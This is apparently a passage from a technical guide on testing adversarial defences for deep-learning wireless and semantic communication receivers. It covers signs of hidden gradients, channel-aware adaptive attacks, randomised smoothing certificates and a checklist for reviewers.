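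Athalye and colleagues tested nine defences from a 2018 conference. Seven relied on hiding their gradients, and the new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly. One system encoded each pixel as a row of ones and zeros and added adversarial training. Its accuracy fell from 80% under the original attack to 30% under the new one, whereas adversarial training without the encoding achieves about 50%. The training used a weak attack, so the model never learned to resist a strong one. Another defence, PixelDefend, uses an image generator to restore each picture before classification, as today's diffusion cleaners do. The new attack cut its accuracy from the reported 46% to 9%.

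Five results should make a reviewer suspect hidden gradients:

- A one-step attack does more damage than a repeated one.
- A black-box attack does more damage than a white-box one.
- An attack with no limit on its size still fails on some inputs.
- Random search finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none.
- A larger budget does not make the attack more successful.

The distilled channel estimator showed the first and last of these signs. But showing none of the five does not prove that a defence's gradients are sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, warn against treating the list as conclusive, especially for defences that add random noise.

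### Averaging over random channels

A wireless channel is random, so it can hide gradients even in a system with no defence. The attacker needs a perturbation that works on average over everything they cannot predict. With $K$ simulated draws of the two channels and the noise, the gradient to follow is

$$\nabla_\delta \mathbb{E}[L] \approx \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \nabla_\delta L\big(f(h_k x + g_k\delta + n_k),\, c\big).$$

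If the attacker knows $h$ and $g$, the tester fixes them and draws only the noise. With 20 draws and 100 steps, the attack takes 2,000 gradient computations per message. The final score should come from new draws, since a perturbation can overfit to the draws used to design it.

In *Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers*, Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues (2020) attacked a simulated receiver that identifies which of 11 modulation types a signal uses. This task does not involve meaning, but it faces the same radio attacks. Perturbations fooled the receiver only when their design accounted for the channel, and a perturbation designed for one receiver had no effect on another. At an SNR of 10 dB, an attacker who knew the exact channel but not the message did more damage than one who knew the message but had limited knowledge of the channel.

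Phase explains much of this. To a first approximation, a perturbation that arrives 60 degrees out of phase has half its intended effect, one at 90 degrees has none, and one beyond 90 degrees helps the receiver. If every phase is equally likely, opposite phases cancel, and the averaged gradient at $\delta = 0$ is exactly zero. A tester who starts the attack there may wrongly conclude that the system is safe. Starting from a random perturbation at full power avoids this problem.

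The tester should run three attackers against both the defended and undefended systems: one who knows the current channel, one who knows only its statistics, and one who ignores it. If the undefended system also withstands the second and third attackers, the defended system's resistance to them is due to fading in the channel, not the defence. Any gain from the defence should appear against the first attacker.

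### Adapting the attack's goal

Averaging also fails if the attack optimises the wrong objective. Tramèr and colleagues examined a detector that adds noise to an image and raises an alarm if the classifier's scores change in an unusual way. Its designers had averaged PGD over the noise, and the detector still caught most attacks. PGD makes the classifier as confident as it can, and that unnatural confidence triggered the alarm. Tramèr and colleagues instead altered each image until its scores matched those of an ordinary image from another class. The detector caught 17% of these attacks, and none when they also averaged over the noise.

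Another defence kept only the largest tenth of the values in each layer, which makes the output jump after tiny changes to the input. Combined with adversarial training, its reported accuracy under attack was 50%. An attack that averaged gradients over 20,000 slightly different inputs smoothed out the jumps and cut accuracy to 0.16%. A third defence combined many classifiers through an error-correcting code, with a reported accuracy of 57%. Its calculation included a numerically unstable logarithm. An attack that removed this step, targeted each wrong label in turn and restarted five times cut accuracy to below 5%.

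Randomness can also let an attacker succeed by repeating the same input. One randomised classifier misread some unaltered test images 5% to 10% of the time, so an attacker could submit one of those images until the classifier misread it. Over a camera link, if each frame has an independent 5% chance of error, a receiver that looks at the same road sign for one second at 30 frames a second has a 79% chance of misreading it at least once.

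Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs its own. Copying their example attacks would therefore not be enough to test a new semantic system.

### Reporting the worst case

Different attacks fool different messages, so the tester should record the most damaging attack for each message, as Athalye and colleagues recommend. Suppose two attacks each fool 30 messages out of 100, with no overlap. Accuracy is 70% under either attack alone, but only 40% if the attacker can choose between them for each message.

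A buyer needs to know a defence's lowest accuracy at any SNR and attack budget the system will face. Fallahreyhani and colleagues report that their defence improves accuracy under PGD by up to 38 percentage points over an undefended system and 13 over the strongest competitor, but these maximum gains don't establish its lowest accuracy. Their receiver also contains a diffusion cleaner, so a reviewer should check that the 20-step PGD attack used gradients computed through it. Accuracy curves should extend to budgets at which accuracy reaches zero, and minimum attack power can then summarise them in a single number.

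Training is also random. *Where to Defend?* averages most of its results over two training seeds. Suppose two runs give BLEU scores of 0.60 and 0.68 under attack. Their average is 0.64, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.51 on either side. Five runs with the same spread would narrow that to 0.07. For a product, the tester should also attack the exact weights that will ship.

### Randomised smoothing

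However good an attack is, a better one may exist. Randomised smoothing, the method behind Yang and colleagues' semantic smoothing, offers a guarantee instead. For a classifier, the receiver takes a vote among many copies of an input, each with fresh noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that if the classifier gives the winning answer with probability at least $p$, where $p$ is above one half, no perturbation of total (Euclidean) size below

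$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change it. Here $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function, as before. To prove the result, they worked out which classifier would be easiest to fool for a given $p$. It has a flat boundary at right angles to the perturbation, and the probability of the original answer falls to

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\right),$$

which stays above one half until $\|\delta\|$ reaches $R$.

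Take a message of 768 real symbols with unit power, so that its energy is 768. With $\sigma = 1$ and $p = 0.99$, $R$ is 2.33, and the certified PSR is

$$10\log_{10}\left(\frac{2.33^2}{768}\right) \approx -21.5 \text{ dB}.$$

The added noise is as strong as the signal, so the classifier must be right 99% of the time at an SNR of 0 dB or worse. The resulting guarantee covers attackers with 0.7% of the signal's power. The attacks at −4 dB in the SemMixed tests had 56 times that power.

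The receiver also has to estimate $p$ from a limited number of copies, so the certificate must use a lower confidence bound on $p$. The table uses 99.9% confidence.

| Copies | Copies that agree | Lower bound on $p$ | $R$ | Certified PSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99 | 0.911 | 1.35 | −26.3 dB |
| 100,000 | 99,000 | 0.989 | 2.29 | −21.7 dB |
| 100,000 | 100,000 | 0.99993 | 3.81 | −17.2 dB |

Even a classifier that never errs cannot be certified beyond −17.2 dB with 100,000 copies at this noise level. Increasing $\sigma$ would extend the radius but make classification harder. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues' classifier had 67% accuracy at $\sigma = 0.25$ and 44% at $\sigma = 1$.

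Certifying one picture with 100,000 noisy copies took 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet. A vote without a certificate, using 100 copies, took 0.15 seconds on ImageNet, but the classifier abstained on 12% of pictures because the vote was too close. Kim and colleagues applied such a vote to their modulation classifier. In one example, 14 of 20 noisy copies gave the right answer and 6 gave the attacker's, so the receiver abstained. An attacker can block a link by forcing abstentions, just as it can by causing false alarms.

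### Why one noisy transmission is not a certificate

The theorem applies to the most common answer over many noise draws. A radio channel adds Gaussian noise, but each transmission supplies only one draw, so channel noise alone does not make a semantic link smoothed. For a perturbation just inside $R$, the right answer may have a probability barely above one half, so a single pass could fail almost half the time. One pass is also not enough to estimate $p$.

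The receiver can fix this without retransmissions by copying the signal it received, adding its own noise to each copy and taking a vote. Only this added noise counts towards $\sigma$. The certificate then means that removing any perturbation smaller than $R$ would not have changed the answer, though the answer could still be wrong for other reasons.

Fading weakens the guarantee further, because $R$ limits the perturbation's size on arrival and a Rayleigh channel can amplify it by any amount. If the legitimate signal's strength is fixed, the attacker's average received power must be 6.6 dB below the certified level for the limit to hold in 99% of fades. In the worked example, that lowers the maximum average power from −21.5 dB to −28.1 dB. Zhang and colleagues note in their survey that retransmission and link adaptation also complicate any fixed certificate. They suggest attaching a certificate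 to each output, with a fallback when channel conditions make it invalid.

Smoothing the received signal does not automatically protect against an attacker's changes to the source. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) applies smoothing to a text encoder's features, and its certificate holds only if the attacker's changes to the text move those features by no more than $R$. If an image encoder can amplify a change tenfold, an $R$ of 2.33 covers source changes only up to 0.233. A majority vote also requires class labels, so it does not apply directly to a decoder that outputs images.

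*Verifying DNN-based Semantic Communication Against Generative Adversarial Noise* uses formal verification. It joins the encoder, decoder and classifier into one network and has a solver search for any permitted combination of blur, attack and channel noise that changes the classifier's answer. A property holds if the solver proves that no such combination exists, which it did for 263 of 600 properties. It proved about half the properties for systems that send 16 features and almost none for those that send 64. The attack limits come from the possible outputs of one trained perturbation generator, so a different generator could produce attacks outside them.

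### Combining defences and counting the cost

Two defences can be weaker together than one alone. Tramèr and colleagues found that many methods made adversarial training less robust when combined with it. A tester should measure each defence alone, all of them together, and the full set with one removed at a time. With four defences, that makes ten systems including the undefended one, while testing every combination would take 16. Each system needs its own adaptive attack, because a perturbation designed for the full set may fail to exploit the weaknesses of a smaller set.

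In their survey, Zhang and colleagues use "operating envelope" to mean the range of utility, robustness, delay and cost that an application can accept. For example, a vehicle link might have to keep at least 85% accuracy on clean messages and 50% under the worst attack, finish within 30 milliseconds and use at most 5% more bandwidth. The figures below are invented and are based on a processor that draws 10 watts.

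| System | Clean accuracy | Worst-case accuracy | Delay | Energy per message | Extra bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 92% | 10% | 5 ms | 0.05 J | 0 |
| Adversarial training | 87% | 55% | 5 ms | 0.05 J | 0 |
| Repair at the receiver | 90% | 25% | 25 ms | 0.25 J | 3% |
| Both | 85% | 52% | 25 ms | 0.25 J | 3% |

Adversarial training and the combination both fit the envelope, but the combination is worse in every column. A paper that compared the combination only with the undefended system would report a gain of 42 points without showing that adversarial training does better. If the deadline shortened to 20 milliseconds, the repair step would no longer fit. According to the survey, most current systems use fixed thresholds that engineers tune in advance for average conditions. The survey recommends monitoring the system in use and counting how often an attack pushes it outside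 the envelope.

Published defences are hard to compare because current evaluations are, according to the survey, "fragmented and ad hoc". It calls for open benchmarks with realistic attackers, changing environments and knowledge bases that fall out of sync, and for results with and without an attack. It also proposes automated attackers that learn from the system's responses, such as a jammer that monitors retransmissions. Tests on real radios matter too, because simulations can miss timing faults, competition for processors and updates lost on a poor control link.

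### A checklist for reviewers

- Does the claim state the attacker's knowledge, point of entry and transmit power?
- Did the undefended baseline have the same bandwidth, power and training SNRs?
- Are clean and attacked results both present, for each class as well as on average?
- Did the attacks converge, with several starting points and at least two different methods?
- Did someone design an attack for the finished defence, including its detector, cleaner and random steps?
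- Do any of the five signs of hidden gradients appear?
- Did the attack account for the channel, and did the undefended system fail under the same attack?
- Do the results cover the full range of SNRs, fading and budgets, with the worst case visible?
- How many training runs were there, and how far apart were their results?
- If there is a certificate, what PSR does it cover, and how many noisy copies does it need?
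- What do the defences cost together in delay, energy, bandwidth and clean accuracy, and does removing one improve the result?
- Can an outsider get the code and weights, or test the product on a real radio link?
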